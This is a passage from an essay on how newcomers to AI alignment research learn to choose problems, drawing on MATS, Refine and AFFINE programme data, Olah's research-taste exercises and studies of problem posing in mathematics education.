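There is also a statistical reason to doubt that working through a list of problems teaches people to choose them well. Whoever compiled the list has discarded the bad problems, so the learner never sees them. She may complete a dozen good problems without discovering what distinguishes them from bad ones.

Suppose she wants to learn whether some cue, such as how surprising the answer would be, is a guide to a problem's quality. Let $r$ be the correlation between the cue and quality across all the problems people might consider. Let $u$ be the standard deviation of quality among the problems she sees, divided by the standard deviation among all of them. If the cue rises in a straight line with quality, plus random error that is the same size for good and bad problems, its correlation with quality on her list is

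$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

Filtering reduces the differences in quality but leaves the random error ($1 - r^2$) as large as before, which weakens the correlation. With $u = 0.4$, a correlation of $r = 0.60$ falls to about 0.29.

The last column below uses a common approximation to estimate how many problems she would have to finish before the correlation was two standard errors above zero.

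| Spread of quality she sees, as a share of the full spread | Correlation on her list | Problems needed to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 11 |
| 70% | 0.46 | 19 |
| 40% | 0.29 | 49 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 182 |

If each problem takes a month, this is the difference between one year and four. The cue is just as useful when she later faces unfiltered problems, but she may not have learned to trust it.

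But if Wentworth is right that most people begin with the same few bad ideas, a newcomer who chooses for herself may have only poor candidates, and she will learn just as little by comparing them. She would learn most from a mixture of good and bad problems. Nanda selected the problems on his list mainly for tractability, so they may still differ a good deal in importance, but finishing them won't tell her which ones were important.

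Someone compiling a list of problems could fix much of this by giving the reasons for each choice and including rejected problems. The learner could rate a mix of chosen and rejected problems before reading the verdicts, and get feedback in minutes instead of months. Nielsen similarly advises researchers to study promising ideas that failed. Nanda already explains why he thinks each area matters. But the learner would be practising against the compiler's judgement and would inherit its mistakes. Nanda now thinks identifying a circuit isn't enough for a new contribution, so a learner who absorbed his reasons in 2022 would have had to revise them.

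### Three projects in three weeks

Three of Wentworth's scholars, Garrett, Chu and Johannes, tried choosing a project for themselves. In *How (not) to choose a research project*, they describe going through three rounds of selection within three weeks.

They each began by building a tree of problems alone. They wrote "Alignment" at the top of a whiteboard, drew arrows to the problems that make it hard, then to the problems that make those hard, and so on. Then they merged the trees and looked for problems that many branches shared. One was that nobody has exact definitions of concepts such as agency, optimisation and value, so they decided to look for a general method of finding such definitions and to try it on simpler concepts, such as roundness or whether a piece of cloth is in a pile.

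Wentworth, their mentor, told them their project was the best he had heard yet. They then read *Probability Theory*, a textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, talked to another alignment researcher, and concluded that the project was bad. They had planned to test their method by having people use it on toy concepts, which would have given them too little information to notice when they were going wrong. They explain in a footnote that Wentworth was enthusiastic because theirs was among the first projects he had looked at, and the others were even worse.

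Next, they planned to improve information theory by adapting two mathematical theories of reasoning under uncertainty. They took the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, who asked for a concrete example of how it would solve alignment. They didn't have a good one and started again.

For their third project, the group planned to compare a language model's parameters before and after reinforcement learning, because such training seemed to make models behave more like agents. Nobody had convinced them that this was a waste of time, and they invited people to try. A commenter replied that "agentiness" was probably too complicated to find directly, and that they would struggle to separate it from changes in the model's abilities or goals. He suggested looking for a simpler version in a much smaller model. The group worried that a small model would show too little, but agreed to try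 the easier version first.

They also drew up 12 heuristics. Among other things, a project should have a fast feedback loop, address a concrete part of a larger problem, yield a lot of information even if it fails, and make sense to the people they explain it to. They should know what success would look like and shouldn't dodge the hard part of alignment. Because they were so inexperienced, they resolved to treat any urge to break these rules as a probable mistake.

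This is some of the better evidence for choosing early. Within three weeks, the group came up with two projects, evaluated them, dropped both, and understood why each had failed. They also learned that a project can be bad even when an experienced mentor praises it, which they could hardly have learned from a list of good problems. Wentworth suggests using how often people change projects as a rough measure of their progress, provided they don't change projects to look good, and the group did well by that measure.

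But the two projects ended because of a book and conversations with experienced researchers, not because of an experiment, and many newcomers have no such researchers to ask. The heuristics came from common research wisdom and advice the group had received, so someone could have given the group much of the list on the first day. The group also says that the alignment game tree, which they had tried earlier, gave them little insight into what to work on, because people mostly argued over whether a given problem applied to a given proposal.

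Garrett and colleagues' conclusion about importance also favours doing some research first. They set out to find the single most important problem in alignment, struggled to come up with ideas, and decided that it's hard to identify that problem without doing research. They now recommend finding a set of very important problems, picking any one for which you have a clever idea, and using the results to learn which problems matter most. They add that this applies less to people who already have technical research experience, so they seem to think experience helps with judging importance. They were writing before they had results from the third project, and nobody ran a comparison group that spent the same three weeks on set problems.

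### Programmes that asked for new directions

Refine, an incubator run by the alignment company Conjecture, went further than Wentworth. According to Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), the field needed far more conceptual approaches than it had. Refine therefore looked for people to develop their own, radically different research agendas. Participants had no individual mentors but got feedback on their ideas.

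In *What I Learned Running Refine*, the organiser scores the result of Refine's only cohort as zero out of five. Two of the five participants were pursuing their own research bets, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still building an agenda, one had found a neglected opportunity in helping the field grow, and one felt the need to learn more before working directly on alignment.

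By other measures, Refine did well. Its five participants wrote about 25 posts, and all of them said they would highly recommend the programme. Several alignment researchers said the participants had a deep model of the problem by the end. The target was also extremely demanding. Even if such a programme succeeded with one participant in five on average, a cohort of five would have no successes about a third of the time.

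The organiser would have started with a broad tour of existing research and exercises in finding flaws in people's models of alignment. He thinks mentors could have helped much more if participants had understood the problem deeply from the start. This supports the idea that newcomers need to know the field before they can choose problems well, but he wanted to teach it through reading and criticism, without starter problems. He also blames the selection process and recruitment from a rather uniform crowd. Most participants scored well on the traits he thinks independent research requires, such as generating their own ideas, but each needed to improve on at least one. He planned no further cohorts, partly because he had come to doubt that creating new researchers was the right goal.

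The organisers of AFFINE tried again in 2026 with thirty people. They argue that funders and programmes reward results within months, which pushes newcomers towards tractable but less important subproblems. They told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but the participants didn't believe it and kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. This continued until the organisers told them plainly to work on ambitious theory and avoid anything they could make much headway on in a month.

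Afterwards, participants rated the seminar's effect on their model of alignment at 8.6 out of 10. *AFFINE a retrospective* concedes that nobody can measure the seminar's main aim, freeing people to think without worrying about output. The ratings also can't show whether participants now choose better problems. Testing that would require comparing their later choices with those of similar people who had spent the month on set problems.

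## The case for practising selection under a mentor's correction

A newcomer can practise choosing problems without working on the ones she chooses. The graduate could spend most of her week on entry 2.18, take an hour or so to write down ideas for other projects, and ask an experienced researcher to rate them. She would lose very little practice at execution and would compare good ideas with bad ones, which she can't do by working through a list of good problems. If this works, newcomers can work on set problems while learning to choose their own.

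The interpretability researcher Chris Olah set out the basic exercises in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). By taste he means roughly the ability to choose good problems. Like Nanda, he thinks slow feedback makes taste hard to develop, so his exercises give the learner feedback that is less reliable but covers far more ideas. He calls the post a rough note and says he is hardly an expert, but he thinks such exercises helped him and a few of the people he mentored.

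### Rating ideas before the mentor does

In Olah's first exercise, the learner writes a list of research ideas, and a mentor she respects rates each one from 1 to 10. The learner thinks about the ratings she disagrees with, then discusses them with the mentor.

Nanda, who credits Olah, adds a step in which the learner privately rates every idea out of 10 before seeing the mentor's ratings. Otherwise she could look at a 3 and easily persuade herself that she'd had doubts all along. When the two ratings differ a lot, she and the mentor try to work out why. Nanda calls this "supervised data" for taste, by analogy with the labelled examples that engineers use to train a model.

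He suggests treating meetings the same way. The learner writes down her questions beforehand, predicts the mentor's answers, and asks about any she predicted wrongly. If the mentor makes a suggestion she didn't expect, she asks where it came from. She also regularly puts the mentor's reasoning into her own words and asks for corrections.

These exercises work well alongside a set problem. Suppose the graduate expects her mentor to suggest testing a larger model, but the mentor instead asks what she would do differently if the circuit turned out to be the same in both families of models. If she has no answer, she learns that she hasn't worked out why that result would matter to her current project, and she can ask the same question about any project she considers later.

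A learner without a mentor can practise on papers. Nanda suggests reading the introduction, predicting the methods and main results, and then reading on to check. The learner gets feedback within minutes, but mostly on how to attack a problem rather than which one to choose. Researchers mainly publish projects that worked, so the learner would also see few bad choices.

Olah doesn't intend his exercises to replace research. He warns that nobody can have taste without hands-on experience, and that some people try to pick the perfect problem before they have any. He recommends that they help with someone else's project or do short projects of their own.

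This also weakens the objection that set problems take time away from choosing. If the graduate spends an hour a week on her list and half an hour discussing it, she will use 15 hours over a programme of ten 40-hour weeks, or less than 4% of her time.

### A worked example

In the invented example below, the graduate and her mentor rate ten ideas related to her question about chatbots that give in. To keep the arithmetic simple, each uses every number from 1 to 10 once, so the ratings are also rankings.

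| Idea | Learner | Mentor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a detector for any lie from a model's internal activity | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Check whether a chatbot that gives in still represents the right answer | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Trace the whole circuit responsible for giving in | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Compare how often a model gives in before and after chat training | 7 | 10 | −3 |
| Test whether models give in more to users who claim expertise | 6 | 6 | 0 |
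| Test whether models give in more as a conversation gets longer | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Repeat a published study of refusals on a newer model | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Test whether a warning in the prompt prevents giving in | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Read 200 conversations in which a chatbot gives in, and sort them by what the user did | 2 | 9 | −7 |
| Measure how often models give in across 20 languages | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With $n$ ideas and a gap of $d$ on each, it is

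$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 126}{990} \approx 0.24.$$

The two ideas with the largest gaps account for 98 of the 126. If the pair leave them out and rank the other eight again, the correlation rises to 0.76. Their taste is similar apart from those two ideas, so they should spend the meeting on them.

The graduate gave the lie detector a 10 because it would obviously make AI safer. Her mentor agrees that it would, but gave it a 3 because she would need examples where she knows the model is lying rather than mistaken, and she has no plan for getting them. They disagree about tractability, not importance. Once she knows this, she can improve the idea, for example by starting with a model trained to hide a particular secret.

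She rated sorting the 200 conversations a 2 because it sounds like clerical work. Her mentor suspects that "giving in" covers several behaviours, such as deferring to a supposed expert and placating an angry person. If so, a probe trained on all of them together could give a muddled result. Reading the conversations would take a day or two and could change how she approaches most of the other ideas.

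They may also have rated different things. Perhaps she judged whether the idea would make a good paper, and he judged whether it would make a good next step. Separate ratings for importance and tractability would make this difference easier to notice.

A single list of ten ideas is weak evidence of her overall taste. Even if her ratings were unrelated to her mentor's, the correlation would typically differ from zero by about 0.33, so 0.24 could easily be luck. Averaging the correlations from twelve monthly lists reduces the typical error to about 0.10. That would give her a reasonable estimate of how well she agrees with her mentor, though agreement is only a proxy for choosing well.

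### How programmes build selection into a project

MATS aims to develop taste alongside technical depth and breadth of knowledge. Its programme grew from 63 scholars in winter 2023–24 to 98 in summer 2025, when it had 57 mentors (MATS, 2025). The summer 2026 programme had about 120 scholars and about 100 mentors.

MATS scholars vary in how much they choose for themselves. In winter 2023–24, mentors most often shaped a scholar's project, though some assigned a topic or offered a list. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a similar mix. Scholars at ARC, a research organisation, discuss possible projects with a mentor and decide together. In a large group with many mentors, scholars hear project pitches and can also pitch their own.

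Halfway through the ten-week winter programme, every scholar had to write a research plan. MATS alumni graded the plans out of 100:

- **Threat model (20 points):** how AI could cause the harm that the scholar wants to prevent.
- **Theory of change (40 points):** how the research would help to prevent it.
- **Activities and outputs (40 points):** what the scholar would do, and what it would produce.

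Scholars could earn up to 60 of the 100 points on their plans for explaining why their work mattered, which they could easily neglect while working on a set problem. The median plan scored 76. But scholars wrote the plans about five weeks into their projects, when many would have been looking for reasons to continue. They would probably get more practice at choosing if they wrote short plans for two or three rival projects before starting one.

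Preetum Nakkiran's suggestion, which Olah includes in his post, comes closer to this. Before committing more than a month to a project, Nakkiran writes a few pages on why the question is interesting, why the answer would be valuable and what he expects to find, then gets feedback.

MATS also ran workshops on making research ideas concrete and on theories of change, as well as seven weekly discussions of AI safety strategy, including one on how to prioritise research. The median scholar attended four of the seven, and just over half of scholars wanted fewer. One scholar said that sparing half a day for the reading and discussion got much harder as deadlines approached. If programmes want scholars to practise choosing problems while they work on a project, they may have to reserve time for it.

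Bau Lab's interpretability course starts with choosing a question. Students write a paragraph on what they want to learn and why, even if it feels premature, and show it to their adviser and other students. Where these readers get confused, the students can see that their own thinking is muddled. Students judge questions by the FINER criteria from clinical research (feasible, interesting, novel, ethical and relevant).

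The course also puts doctoral students from other fields in teams with machine learning students. If a team wants to study how a model represents legal precedent and its lawyer seems uninterested, the others should find out why. They may learn in the second week, rather than the eighth month, that no lawyer cares about the answer. Even a lawyer who knows nothing about neural networks is better placed than an interpretability mentor to judge whether the question matters in law.

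### Whether scholars' taste improves

At the beginning and end of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked scholars to rate their own research taste. A 5 meant they could tell when they were stuck but might not be able to find a better direction. An 8 meant they could typically find and pursue fruitful directions independently, and a 10 meant they could lead a research team. Mentors rated the scholars once, halfway through.

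| Skill | Average change in scholars' own ratings | Mentors' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Technical depth | +1.53 | 7.4 |
| Breadth of knowledge | +1.93 | 6.9 |
| Research taste | +1.35 | 7.2 |
| Theory of change | +1.25 | 7.0 |

These are the most recent ratings of taste that MATS has published for a whole cohort. They are mildly encouraging, but the scholars had just spent ten weeks trying hard to improve and might well have expected some progress. Their standards could also have changed. MATS suggests that some scholars' ratings fell because they realised they had known less than they thought, and the same effect could hide real progress in others. MATS had no comparison group, and the scholars did many things besides practising selection. The question also covered noticing confusion and changing course, so a scholar could have improved at those without getting better at choosing problems.

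The mentors' ratings can't show improvement because each mentor gave them only once. Mentors may also find it hard to judge taste separately from a scholar's other qualities. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) is an unsigned analysis of data from later cohorts, hosted outside MATS's own website, so its figures should be treated with some caution. One part of it, *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, attributes 60% to 69% of the variation in mentors' ratings to a single factor, roughly how good the mentor thinks the scholar is overall. These later evaluations no longer included a rating for taste. The four ratings were for domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission, according to *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*.

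*Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* gives little reason to treat research plans as a measure of good selection. The rank correlation between plan grades and mentors' evaluations was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts, and the correlation with later publications was close to zero in all three. The mentors weren't rating taste, so the grades could still reflect a skill that the evaluations missed. Scholars in the latest cohort also had only about six months to publish. Still, nobody has shown that scholars who write better plans go on to choose better problems.

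For summer 2026, MATS tried to measure taste before admission by having applicants to some mentors evaluate a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 of these applicants. A randomly chosen applicant whom at least one mentor ranked for a place had a higher taste score than a randomly chosen unranked applicant about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A composite score based on research, technical and soft skills did about equally well, at 62%.

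The taste score and the composite correlated at only 0.03. This could be because judging a research direction and carrying out research are largely separate skills, which would count against the idea that practice at execution directly trains selection. But most of these applicants had already passed a cut based on the composite, and removing the weakest applicants tends to shrink such correlations. The test also measured only how well applicants judged a direction someone else had written, not how well they could come up with one.

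### What mentors said about learning to judge problems

In 2022–23, a contractor for MATS interviewed seven current and former mentors about what they valued in scholars. One quality they valued was a strong, concrete model of AI safety, meaning an understanding of what could go wrong and what might help. A graduate would need such a model to judge whether an idea matters.

The mentors disagreed about how people acquire good models. Some emphasised talking to people who already have them and spending a lot of time trying to solve problems. One of them said the best way was to work closely with a mentor who has good models, and that there was no good substitute. Others emphasised spending a lot of time thinking about the problem for oneself. Mentors also thought scholars undervalue reading, and one had read everything on Paul Christiano's blog.

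Rating exercises combine the two approaches, provided that the learner commits to her own answer before hearing the mentor's. Otherwise she is only talking to an expert. She also needs to hear the mentor's view afterwards, because without it she may repeat the same mistake for months.

The interviews also suggest a practical reason to keep working on an assigned problem. Many scholars became discouraged when they couldn't quickly find a promising direction, or when their first one or two failed. The most promising scholars stayed curious and energetic without a clear direction. Someone whose ideas get low ratings every week may find it easier to continue if her main project is going well.

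However, the learner needs a mentor with enough time and experience. In a survey of alumni, MATS found that the mentors who provided less value generally had very little time for their scholars or had done less mentoring. The median scholar in winter 2023–24 estimated that their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them. Rating ten ideas would fit into those two hours, but it would leave less time for the scholar's questions about the project.

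### Learning to agree with a mentor

The graduate wants to learn which problems matter, but these exercises teach her to predict what her mentor thinks. If he overrates circuit tracing, she can reach a perfect correlation with his judgments by overrating it too. Nanda himself warns that many mentors aren't great researchers and may have bad taste.

Two of the researchers whose suggestions Olah collected go further. Christian Szegedy says that most of the errors in his research came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that people initially called most of his best work useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov advises junior researchers not to listen to their advisers at all, because established researchers have their own agendas, though he jokes that this applies to his advice too. Olah sees a lot of truth in Szegedy's point but warns of survivorship bias, because people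 who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice. He also suspects that many doctoral students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start, while others would thrive.

One remedy is to ask several mentors. Suppose each mentor's ratings have a correlation of $v$ with importance and $c$ with every other mentor's ratings. If the graduate learns to reproduce the average of $k$ mentors, her ratings will have a correlation with importance of

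$$\frac{v\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)c}}.$$

If $v$ is 0.5, copying one mentor gives her 0.5. Copying the average of four mentors gives her only 0.54 if they mostly agree ($c = 0.8$), but 0.73 if they often disagree ($c = 0.3$), because more of their mistakes cancel out. Nobody knows the real values, but she'd probably learn more from a second mentor with a different approach than from a colleague of the first. Olah similarly suggests finding a nearby school of research with very different taste and stating the strongest version of its view.

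A newcomer may struggle to find mentors whose mistakes are independent of one another. MATS describes its system as a "chain of trust", in which it chooses advisers, who choose mentors, who choose scholars, who often choose the projects. People at each step could easily favour those who share their assumptions. To counter this, MATS wants expert opinions on research directions from a range of perspectives within the field, though researchers outside the field might disagree with all of them.

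Another remedy is to learn the mentor's reasons as well as his ratings, which is why the discussion and the paraphrasing are important. The graduate can't check a rating of 3, but she can check the claim that nobody has good examples of a model lying. If she finds good examples, she has a reason to raise her own rating and can ask him to raise his. Reasons about tractability are often easy to check this way. But if he says that tracing circuits won't make advanced AI safer, she has no quick experiment that would settle the question, though she may be able to find holes in his argument.

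She can also keep her lists and compare the ratings with what happens. Olah recommends that researchers pay attention when someone else tries one of their ideas, since those who brainstorm a lot will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they pursue. After two years, other people may have tried a dozen of the graduate's ideas, and she can see whether she or her mentor predicted better. People publish failures less often than successes, so she should ask around before she concludes that nobody tried an idea. She will mostly learn from published results whether an idea worked, and she may have to wait much longer to learn whether it mattered.

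## Evidence from mathematics education on solving and posing problems

Mentors disagree about whether solving given problems makes people better at choosing their own, and they mostly have to rely on impressions, but researchers in mathematics education have some data. Children spend years at school solving problems that a teacher or textbook author wrote, and since the 1980s researchers have asked some of them to write problems instead. If practice at solving problems makes people better at writing them, the effect should be fairly easy to detect in school mathematics, where both skills draw on the same knowledge and a test of either takes a few minutes.

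### A typical posing task

Math Teachers' Circle's *Problem Posing* quotes Edward Silver's 1994 definition of problem posing, which includes both making a new problem and reformulating a given one. Silver adds that people can do this before, during or after solving a problem. By this definition, the graduate poses a problem even when she only adapts a published study to a different model.

Cai (1998), in *An Investigation of U.S. and Chinese Students' Mathematical Problem Posing*, gave a typical task to 181 American and 223 Chinese sixth graders. It showed four figures made of dots. The first has rows of one, two and three dots, the second has rows of two, three and four, and so on, so the $n$th figure has $3n + 3$ dots. The task was to help a teacher set homework about the pattern by writing as many problems as possible. The students had 15 minutes for this task and four short calculations.

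Cai sorted the problems by what they asked about and by whether they went beyond the four figures on the page:

| Type | About the figures shown | Beyond the figures shown |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | How many dots does the 2nd figure have? | How many dots does the 100th figure have? |
| Comparative | How many more dots does the 3rd figure have in its second row than in its first? | How many more dots does the 100th figure have than the 99th? |
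| Rule-based | Not possible | What rule turns each figure into the next? |

A student can answer the question about the 2nd figure by counting, but she has to work out the rule to find that the 100th figure has 303 dots. Problems in the right-hand column are therefore some evidence that the writer was thinking about the pattern's structure.

In each country, about 80% of the problems the sixth graders wrote concerned only the figures shown, and about 12% went beyond them. About 5% had nothing to do with mathematics or with the pattern. Most of the students could write a sensible problem, but fewer than a third wrote any that extended the pattern.

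### What the meta-analyses measure

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average effect. Since the studies use different tests, researchers first convert each result to a common scale, usually Hedges' $g$. For two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ students with average scores $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$,

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1 + n_2) - 9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s},$$

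where $s$ is the standard deviation of scores within the groups. The term in brackets corrects for small samples and makes little difference with two classes of 30. If $g$ is 0.72 and scores follow a bell curve, about 76% of students in the first group score above the average of the second.

Several meta-analyses find that practice at posing problems helps students. Across 21 studies from 1990 to 2019, the average effect on solving, posing, attitudes and achievement combined is 0.64. *Effects of Engaging in Problem-Posing Interventions on Learners' Cognitive Mathematics Outcomes* (Ran, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found an average effect of 0.53 across 26 studies from 2002 to 2024. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Problem Posing Strategies on Students' Learning* (Kul, 2020) separated the outcomes of 20 studies and found effects of 1.33 on solving and 1.15 on the level of the problems students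 posed. These effects deserve less weight because they are much larger than the other averages and the paper isn't peer reviewed. *Enhancing mathematical problem posing competence* (Zhang, Stylianides and Stylianides, 2024) covered only attempts to improve posing itself and found an average effect of 0.72.

However, the argument over starter problems is about the effect in the opposite direction:

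| What students practised | What the test measured | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Posing | Various outcomes together | 0.64 |
| Posing | Cognitive outcomes in mathematics | 0.53 (Ran and colleagues) |
| Posing | Solving | 1.33 (Kul) |
| Posing | Posing | 0.72 (Zhang and colleagues), 1.15 (Kul) |
| Solving | Posing | No average from these reviews |

The average results in this literature show that posing problems can improve solving, which is a good reason for teachers to use it. They don't show that a newcomer who works through a list of given problems will get better at finding her own, though people sometimes cite the literature as evidence that solving and posing strengthen each other.

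The 0.72 is the most relevant of these figures, because it suggests that people can learn to pose problems by practising and getting help. It is probably too high. Small studies tended to have larger effects than big ones, which can happen when journals reject small studies with disappointing results. When Zhang and colleagues used a standard method to fill in the studies that might be missing, the average fell to 0.51, although they didn't think there was enough evidence to conclude that publication bias was the cause. Effects were also larger in the studies that had no control group and only compared students before and after, perhaps because students improve for other reasons or do better on a test the second time.

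### Why the control groups matter

A study could test transfer in the relevant direction, from solving to posing, by giving one group ordinary problems to solve and then measuring how well its members pose problems. Control groups in posing studies sometimes get roughly this treatment. For example, in a study by Putra and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues include, one class of ninth graders learned a strategy for posing problems while another had conventional lessons.

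But $g$ compares the two groups, so it doesn't measure how much the control group improved. Suppose two classes both start with an average of 10 points on a posing test, with a standard deviation of 5. After a month, the class that practised posing averages 13.6 and the class that practised solving still averages 10. Ignoring the small-sample correction, $g$ is 0.72, and solving hasn't transferred. If the classes instead reach 16.6 and 13, $g$ is still 0.72, but solving has improved posing by 0.6 standard deviations. To know whether solving transfers, we need the control group's own gain, but Zhang and colleagues report only the difference between groups.

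If both classes spend equal time, $g$ reflects $b - a$ from the first section's algebra, which is the advantage of an hour of choosing over an hour on set problems. We can't determine $a$ itself from it. A positive difference would still support the people who worry about lost practice, because it would mean the time was better spent on posing.

Even that conclusion is shaky, because the control groups did different things. In at least four of the 26 studies, both groups posed problems. One of these compared posing on a computer with posing on paper, and another compared posing homework with and without worked examples. Some of the interventions also mixed posing with solving. Cankoy's fifth graders solved a set of textbook problems before they wrote problems for their friends. The average of 0.72 therefore combines different kinds of comparison, and only some of them compare posing with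 solving.

### Whether good solvers pose better problems

Other evidence comes from comparing good and poor problem solvers. In 1996, Silver and Cai asked more than 500 middle school students to write three questions about a driving situation, and tested their problem solving with eight other tasks. According to Cai, the students' posing and solving scores were highly correlated, and good solvers wrote more mathematical problems, and more complex ones, than poor solvers did. Cai's own study also found a link between posing and solving among Chinese students.

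A positive correlation between students' solving and posing scores could arise because solving trains people to pose, because posing trains people to solve, or because a third factor helps with both. For example, if general mathematical ability has a correlation of 0.7 with each score and nothing else connects the two, the scores will have a correlation of $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$, even if practising one skill does nothing for the other. The correlation would be more informative if the students had equal ability and differed only in how many problems they had solved.

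The comparison between countries is interesting because the Chinese students were much better at the routine work. About 70% of them got all four calculations right, compared with about 30% of the Americans. They also did better at continuing the dot pattern, with 85% drawing both of the required figures correctly, compared with 61%. When they posed problems, they wrote more of them, but the mix was similar:

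| | Chinese students | American students |
|---|---|---|
| Problems per student | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| Share of problems that went beyond the figures shown | 13% | 12% |
| Students who wrote at least one such problem | 32% | 28% |

The Chinese students mostly wrote more problems of every kind. If better solving had led to better posing, a larger share of their problems might have extended the pattern. They may have written more problems just because students had 15 minutes for both the calculations and the writing, so those who calculated quickly had longer to write. Schools in the two countries also differ in many other ways, and sorting problems into a few categories is a crude measure of their quality. The comparison is only slight evidence that practice at solving does more for the number of problems people can write than for how far-reaching those problems are.

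Learners get most of their mathematical problems from teachers and textbooks, as Jeremy Kilpatrick pointed out in 1987. Students and teachers have therefore spent years solving given problems, but Zhang and colleagues report that both often pose problems that are irrelevant, unclear or impossible to solve. This also suggests that transfer from solving to posing is weak. Some researchers blame a lack of practice at posing. Another reason, Crespo and Sinclair suggest, is that people don't get enough chance to explore a situation before posing a problem about it. A tightly scoped research problem also cuts exploration short, as the graduate found with entry 2.18.

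Still, these people might have posed even worse problems if they had never solved any. Somebody who doesn't know what a standard deviation is can't write a good question about it, and people probably learn what it is by solving problems. The evidence fits the view that solving problems gives people knowledge they need for posing but isn't enough to make them good at it.

Nanda's argument also depends on practice at solving problems making later practice at choosing them more instructive. The evidence from schools is mildly discouraging on this point. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Zhang and colleagues found that training in posing problems had much smaller effects on teachers than on schoolchildren, by about 0.9 standard deviations for trainee teachers and 1.0 for working teachers. The teachers had presumably solved far more problems than the children, so one might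 have expected the training to help them more.

Another explanation is that teachers may already be better at posing problems and so have less room to improve. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that people who did well under conventional teaching are less motivated to pose problems, and that teachers worry about what would suit their pupils. They estimated 11 coefficients from only 30 effects, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. If they are right about motivation, years of success with set problems could leave people less interested in finding their own. The previous sections' arguments for starting with set problems leave out this drawback.

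### Posing or solving before a lesson

Manu Kapur has run experiments that compare solving and posing problems more directly. He studies what students should do before a lesson on a new concept, so his tests measure how well they learn the concept, not how well they pose problems. His results are still relevant to what each activity prepares people for.

*The preparatory effects of problem solving versus problem posing on learning* (Kapur, 2015) reports two randomised experiments in which students either attempted a given problem or wrote their own before being taught the same concept. In one experiment, the students who wrote problems also solved them where they could. They later did better on unfamiliar kinds of problem than the students who had attempted the given one, and about as well on procedures and understanding. In the other experiment, the problem-writing group only wrote problems.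 They understood the concept less well than the students who had attempted the given problem, but still did better on unfamiliar kinds of problem, by a smaller margin than in the first experiment.

In *Examining the preparatory effects of problem generation and solution generation*, Kapur (2017) randomly divided 72 ninth graders at a private school in India into two groups to find out what solving problems adds to posing them. All the students had an hour to write as many mathematical questions as they could about a table of the goals two football strikers had scored in 11 games. One group also had to answer their questions where possible, and the other group were told not to. Everyone then had an hour's lesson on the standard deviation, which the school normally teaches two years later, followed by a test.

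| Average per student | Wrote questions only | Wrote and answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| Answers written | None | 3.6 |
| Calculating a standard deviation (out of 10) | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Understanding the concept (out of 10) | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| Unfamiliar kind of problem (out of 10) | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The students who answered some of their questions wrote only about half as many, but they scored 0.65 standard deviations higher on understanding the concept. The other differences in test scores were small enough to be due to chance.

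The unfamiliar problems required students to compare results on different scales. In one, a sprinter won in 11 seconds when the finalists averaged 12 with a standard deviation of 1, and a swimmer won in 40 seconds when the finalists averaged 45 with a standard deviation of 10. The sprinter did better because she was one standard deviation faster than the average, while the swimmer was only half a standard deviation faster. The question had four possible answers, so a student who guessed on questions like this would average 2.5 out of 10. Neither group did much better than that, so it is hard to tell whether answering their own questions helped.

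These experiments give some support for letting newcomers choose their own problems early, since writing problems seems to have taught students something that attempting a given problem didn't. But they also suggest that coming up with problems works better when people try to solve some of them. The graduate might learn more by listing ten ideas and spending an afternoon on each of the best two than by listing twenty and stopping there. Kapur warns that his 2017 results come from a single experiment with one topic and one type of student, and that other researchers need to repeat it.

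Older evidence also suggests that a fixed goal can limit what people learn from solving problems. Kapur describes geometry experiments from the early 1980s in which John Sweller and colleagues asked some students to find a particular angle in a diagram and others to find as many angles as they could. The second group later did better on similar problems. Sweller argues that working towards a goal takes up attention that students could otherwise use to notice how the problem works. Mentors could apply this without giving up set problems. Instead of asking the graduate whether two circuits match, her mentor could ask her to find out whatever she can about the circuit in the new model. Sweller measured how well students solved problems afterwards, so it is only a guess that this would help her pose better ones.

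### How art students found something to draw

School experiments rarely follow people into their careers, but the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi did so in a study of art students that began in the 1960s. Sawyer, in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, describes the study as the origin of the idea of problem finding. Sawyer greatly admires the work and did his doctorate under Csikszentmihalyi.

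Thirty-one students each had an hour to draw a still life, using any of 27 objects that included a bunch of grapes, a gearshift and a glass prism. About half of them quickly chose some objects, arranged them and sketched an outline, then spent the rest of the hour developing it. The others kept handling the objects, changing the arrangement and starting again, some for as long as 50 minutes. Critics considered their drawings more original and aesthetically compelling.

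Five years after the students graduated, the researchers traced 27 of them and asked about gallery shows, sales and other signs of success. Those who had spent longer looking for a problem were far more successful. Of the 11 who had spent the least time looking, eight had left art altogether.

This is one of the few studies to connect how people find problems with what happens to them years later, but 11 people is a very small group. If eight of them left, the true rate for students like them could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 90%. Sawyer gives no matching figure for the other 16, and many art graduates end up in other jobs. The researchers also didn't assign students to explore or to settle quickly. Students who cared more about art might have both explored longer and persisted longer in a difficult career, without one causing the other.

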